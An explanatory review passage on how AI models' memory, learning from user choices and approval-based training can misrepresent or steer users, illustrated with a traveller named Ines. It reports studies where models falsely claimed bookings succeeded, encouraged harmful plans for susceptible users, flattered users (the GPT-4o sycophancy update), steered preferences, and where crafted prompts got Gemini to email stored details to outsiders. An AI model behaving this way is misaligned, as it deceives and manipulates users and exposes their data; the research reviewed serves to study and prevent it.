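In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested five assistants from the outside. They invented two people with 83 personal details each, from diet to medical history, and mentioned the details in ordinary conversations on free accounts in June and July 2026. They made many of the details unusual so that an assistant would be unlikely to guess them. They then deleted the chats but kept the memory, and compared each assistant's memory page with what the assistant revealed when asked.

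The first three columns give percentages of the 83 details. The last gives the percentage of answers that still revealed a detail 48 hours after the researchers deleted both the chats and the memory.

| Assistant | Shown on the memory page | Revealed by "What do you remember about me?" | Revealed when asked about each detail | Still revealed after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8 | 31.3 | 71.1 | 26.7 |
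| Replika | 38.6 | 42.2 | 48.2 | 13.4 |
| Copilot | 0 | 18.1 | 34.9 | 23.8 |
| Gemini | 0 | 16.9 | 30.1 | 0 |
| Claude | 25.3 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.6 |

On average, asking about each detail separately revealed 21 percentage points more of the details than the memory page did. The gap was largest for Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini, and there was no gap for Claude. Asking the assistant a general question about what it remembers was not a reliable check either. Claude mentioned only 6% of the details in its answer, although its memory page showed 25%.

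These results don't prove that the assistants keep a hidden profile. ChatGPT still revealed details after a full deletion, so some of the details in the earlier test may have come from chats that its systems had not finished deleting. The makers acknowledge that deletion can take time. Either way, Ines can't correct information that she can't see.

Jarin and colleagues also pasted in text that contained phrases such as "remember this", then asked for help with it. This raised the share of details stored from 40% to 65% for Copilot and from 31% to 47% for Claude. The pasted text in the study described the account holder, but if Ines pasted in an email from João that said "remember, I only stay in the old town", the assistant might store his preference as hers.

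Stored details can also leak when an assistant acts. Gemini was the only one of the five that would send emails by itself. In a test, prompts designed to draw out stored details got it to send them to an outside recipient in 31.9% of attempts. Users can't take back such an email, so an assistant should be very confident before it includes anything from the user's profile.

The audit used only two invented people and no paid accounts. These products also change quickly. Gemini had no visible memory in the summer but was getting a summary page by November.

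### How often users correct entries

None of these studies counted how often users correct what an assistant has stored. The nearest figure comes from Dash and colleagues, who found that 25 people had asked ChatGPT at least once to store, change or forget something, making 84 such requests in total. That count doesn't separate corrections from new information, and it leaves out any changes users made on the settings page.

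Corrections are probably rare compared with errors. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people accepted many faulty responses even when the requirements were on the same screen and the researchers had asked them to check. A wrong entry in a profile is harder to notice, because users mostly see the results, which can be good anyway. *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants with five memory systems by having them help 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden facts and preferences. The assistants completed nearly every task, but so did one with no memory. When the researchers tried to reconstruct the hidden facts from what the systems had stored, their reconstructions scored only about 0.6 out of 1.

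An assistant therefore shouldn't treat an entry as confirmed just because nobody has objected to it. Zaman and Hoque suggest showing a short notice with "Undo" and "Edit" whenever the assistant saves something about the user's health. For everyday preferences, that many notices could become a burden. The assistant could instead mention an entry when it first affects a decision, for example "I chose this hotel because you usually stay with the chain". Ines can then correct both the booking and the reason for it in one reply.

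## When the assistant influences the choices it learns from

Ines mostly chooses among the flights and hotels her assistant shows her, and the assistant then learns from her choices. This feedback loop can have three effects. Suggestions can change what Ines books without changing her tastes. Repeated suggestions can also change her tastes. And if a company trains the assistant on users' approval, it may learn to please or steer her instead of helping her.

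### A preference that doesn't exist

Suppose Ines likes two Lisbon hotels equally, one by the river and one by the castle. Looking around takes time, so she accepts whichever one the assistant suggests 70% of the time and books the other 30% of the time. The assistant always suggests the river hotel. It records about 70 stays by the river for every 30 by the castle, and the logit choice model (with $\beta = 1$) turns that into a utility gap of

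$$u(\text{river}) - u(\text{castle}) = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

The true gap is zero, but more bookings only make the assistant more confident in its wrong estimate, which gives it a reason to suggest the river hotel again.

An assistant that starts out favouring neither hotel could reach the same result. Suppose it suggests whichever hotel Ines has booked more often, and picks at random when they are tied. Chance then determines which hotel is recorded as her favourite, because once one is five bookings ahead, the probability that the other ever catches up is $(0.3/0.7)^5$, or about 1.4%.

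The error grows as the assistant does more of the work. If it books the river hotel without asking and Ines switches only 5% of the time, the same calculation gives a gap of 2.9.

### Recording and varying the suggestions

The assistant can correct the error by treating its suggestion as a separate cause. Let $g$ be the utility gap in favour of the river hotel and $s$ the pull of a suggestion. The log odds that Ines books the river hotel are $g + s$ when the assistant suggests it and $g - s$ when it suggests the castle hotel. An assistant that always suggests the river hotel learns only that $g + s = 0.85$. Ines could have a real preference and ignore suggestions, or have no preference and follow them. These explanations make different predictions only when the assistant suggests the castle hotel:

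| Assistant suggests | River bookings if she is indifferent | River bookings if she prefers it and ignores suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| River hotel | 70% | 70% |
| Castle hotel | 30% | 70% |

Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely. If the assistant then suggests the castle hotel ten times and Ines books it seven times, indifference becomes about 30 times as likely as the other explanation.

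The assistant also has to record what it suggested each time. If it suggests the castle hotel on 10 trips out of 100, Ines will still book the river hotel about 66 times even if she likes both equally. From those totals alone, the assistant would infer a gap of 0.66 in favor of the river hotel.

Varying its suggestions means the assistant will occasionally make a worse one. If Ines does prefer the river hotel, she has to spend time rejecting the other one, or she accepts it and enjoys her stay less. The assistant should therefore vary its suggestions only when it is unsure and a mistake would do little harm. For example, it could alternate between two similar hotels near her meeting, but it shouldn't suggest a flight that lands after the meeting. It also shouldn't tell her that a randomly chosen hotel is her best match. It could instead show both hotels in random order without recommending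 either, but then Ines has to choose.

### Loops that many users share

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated a loop with 100 users. Each user had fixed preferences, knew most of what there was to know about an item before choosing it, and favoured items near the top of the list. They tested four common recommendation methods, including ones based on popularity and on the choices of a user's friends. For comparison, they added a system that recommended items at random and an ideal one with access to everyone's true preferences.

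When the systems learned only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal system, and the effect soon faded. Users' choices kept becoming more alike when the systems retrained after every round on choices they had already influenced, with no matching gain in how much users liked the items. The users who benefited least from the system tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's. Nobody's tastes changed in this simulation, so suggestions alone produced the effect.

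Shared suggestions can also make users look more similar than they are. Suppose Ines and João are both indifferent between the two hotels, and the assistant always suggests the same hotel to both of them, picking each hotel half the time. They will agree on 58% of bookings instead of 50%. The usual correction for chance agreement then gives a similarity of 0.16, although they have no taste in common. Varying the suggestions independently for each user removes this error.

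Chaney and colleagues advise companies to log what a system recommended as well as what users did. In a preliminary test, they reweighted the data, much as search engines correct click data for a result's position on the page. The reweighting made users better off and their choices less alike.

### When suggestions change what the user likes

After two years at the river hotel, Ines may really prefer it, because she knows the staff and the way to the tram. If the assistant now varies its suggestions, she will book the river hotel even when it suggests the castle one. Her bookings show what she likes today, but not whether she would have come to like the river hotel without the assistant. To find out, a company would have to give comparable users different suggestions for months and then compare their tastes.

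In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used a simulation to study how recommenders change users' preferences. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the recommendations to satisfy. Users with certain tastes behaved more predictably, which made them easier to please. A recommender that planned ahead therefore gained by moving users towards those tastes, and it did so strongly. A recommender that considered only the next choice moved them less.

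The researchers then trained a recommender with a penalty for changing people. It had to find items that users would also have enjoyed with their initial preferences, and with the preferences they would have developed if they had received random recommendations. These scores show how well each system's items suited users, judged by each set of preferences:

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
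|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planned ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planned ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A company that measured only engagement, the first column, would choose the system that changed its users most. The penalty cut engagement by about 30%.

Carroll and colleagues designed their setting to reward steering, so the results don't show how common the problem is. The penalty also discourages welcome changes. If an assistant introduced Ines to night trains and she came to love them, her initial preferences would count against the suggestion.

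### Which preferences should count

In that table, the system that planned ahead without a penalty is the best by one set of preferences and the worst by the other two. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked which set an AI system should try to satisfy. They let the reward function change over time. Let $r_k(x_t)$ be how the person, with the preferences she has at step $k$, would judge what happens at step $t$. An assistant could maximise any of these totals over $H$ steps:

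$$\text{earlier: } \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_0(x_t) \qquad \text{at the time: } \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(x_t) \qquad \text{later: } \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_H(x_t)$$

Suppose Ines gets a utility of 1 from a night in a guesthouse and 0 from a night in a chain hotel. After three nights in chain hotels her taste would change, and she would get 2 from a chain and 0 from a guesthouse. Over ten trips of one night each, the totals are:

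| Judged by | Always guesthouses | Always chain hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Her earlier preferences | 10 | 0 |
| Her preferences at the time of each trip | 10 | 14 |
| Her later preferences | 10 | 20 |

One reason to follow her earlier preferences is that the assistant had not yet influenced them. But an assistant that always followed them would hold her to tastes she had outgrown, and could even make her unhappy. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one. If it did, he would come to hate the life, but judged by his earlier preferences, the assistant should still keep him writing poetry.

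Using Ines's preferences at the time respects that she is the one sleeping in the room, but it rewards the assistant for changing those preferences. In the example, the assistant earns more reward by steering her to chain hotels when it plans for more than six trips. Planning for fewer trips would prevent this, but not influence that is rewarded immediately, such as clickbait.

Ines's later preferences benefit from hindsight, since people often understand their own wants better after living with the results. They are also the easiest for an assistant to exploit, because her original objections no longer count.

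A fourth answer is to follow the user's considered preferences, those she would have after careful thought and with good information. This suits people who want protection from their own impulses. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food anyway. The first request probably reflects her considered preference, but she may have decided on reflection that the rule was too strict. Someone has to judge which request to treat as the considered one, and that judgement can be wrong.

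The researchers compared eight possible objectives and found that each either encouraged unwanted influence or was too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective lets an assistant act only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would be at least as well off as if the assistant had done nothing. Finding Ines's usual guesthouse at a lower price would pass this test, but moving her to chain hotels would not. In many situations, the assistant can pass only by doing nothing.

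For everyday bookings, a reasonable compromise is for the assistant to book according to Ines's current preferences and get no credit for making her easier to please. She may still change her mind after a good night in a chain hotel, but the assistant would have no reason to try to bring that about. This doesn't settle Alice's case. Her assistant could have asked, when she made the rule, whether she wanted to be able to cancel it.

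### Training on approval

So far, the assistant has only tried to predict Ines's choices or satisfy her preferences. Training on users' ratings adds another problem, because a reply can earn approval without being good. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes small language models trained repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. One model was a booking assistant whose booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failures and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted them. The model learned to say it had made the booking, or sometimes to try to talk the user out of the trip.

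In a second test, users asked a chatbot about harmful plans, such as taking drugs. When only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It could do this even when nothing in the conversation described them as gullible. An assistant with a detailed profile of each user would have more information for identifying such people.

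Average scores can easily hide such behaviour. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none from the susceptible 2%. The trained models also often showed nothing unusual on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three quarters of it, though it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. In the booking test, it stopped the assistant from lying, but the assistant then discouraged people from booking, which is harder to detect. Real users may be harder to exploit than these simulated ones, but the problem can arise even if only a small minority are as easy to exploit.

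Five months after this work appeared, a milder version of the problem reached real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users when it shouldn't have. The updated model also reinforced users' anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

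The update included a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Those other changes included how the model used memory, so it's unclear how much the ratings contributed. Before the release, test users had liked the model and most of OpenAI's measurements looked good. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It has since said it will block a release over bad behaviour even when users like the model.

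Later research suggests that people don't favour agreeable replies in every setting. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human judgements about chatbot replies. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. In the five-country Community Alignment study, the figures were nearly equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%.

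The difference was larger when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The two groups saw different conversations, so the comparison isn't exact. But users' ratings of a personal assistant resemble Chatbot Arena's votes more closely, because in both cases people judge replies to their own questions.

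One remedy is to ask for ratings later. If Ines rates a booking after the trip instead of right after the assistant confirms it, a false confirmation no longer earns a thumbs-up. But the company has to wait weeks for each rating and will get fewer of them, and some will reflect things the assistant didn't control, such as the weather.

### Does memory make assistants more agreeable?

Sycophancy can also come from what an assistant has stored about a user, without any further training. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 students. They then gave five models ten personal conflicts in which a Reddit community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest any fault at all. The models answered with no information about a student,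 with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile that condensed them:

| Model | Sycophantic replies, no information | Change with full conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

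For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it was based on. This may be partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply.

Another explanation, from Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) in *Recalling Too Well*, is that memory systems store what the user said and leave out the assistant's correction. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, and they then asked the model a related question. They counted how often the model switched from a correct answer, given without any context, to the one that fitted the user's mistake. On moral questions with a widely accepted answer, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when given the conversation itself and 41.2% of the time when given memories from Mem0. On science and medical questions, the figures were 1.1% and 3.5%.

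Mem0's rate on moral questions was 42.1% when the user had rejected the assistant's correction, but 6.9% when the user had accepted it. Suppose Ines once insisted that 30 minutes is always enough to change planes, and the assistant explained why it often isn't. If the assistant stores only "comfortable with 30-minute connections", it has recorded her mistaken belief as a preference. It may then book her a 30-minute connection, and if she makes it, she will be even more certain that she was right.

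More recent tests confirm that profiles can increase sycophancy, but the size of the increase varies widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on claims written for invented users. Putting the user's profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Using another person's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question.

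In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models. They searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so the figure reflects worst-case rather than typical performance.

Bensal and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the problem in Mem0. The second column below gives the rate of switching to the user's mistaken answer on moral questions, and the third gives accuracy on a separate test of remembering past conversations:

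| What the model receives | Switched to the mistaken answer | Remembered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0's memories | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| The same, with a warning that they may be wrong | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Memories that also draw on the assistant's replies | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| A summary of both sides of the conversation | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Each remedy has drawbacks. The warning slightly reduced the use of correct memories. Including the assistant's replies worked better, but Mem0 often recorded the correction as something the user believed, alongside the original mistake. The summaries did best, but the study had no method for updating them, so contradictions would build up. A memory that kept the two speakers apart would avoid attributing the assistant's correction to the user. For Ines, it could record "thinks 30 minutes is enough to change planes; the assistant disagreed".

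An assistant could also leave the profile out when a question has a factual answer, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest. But the answers to many practical questions depend on details in the profile. If Ines asks whether she can change planes in 30 minutes, the assistant should ignore her opinion about connections but consider that she travels with hand luggage.
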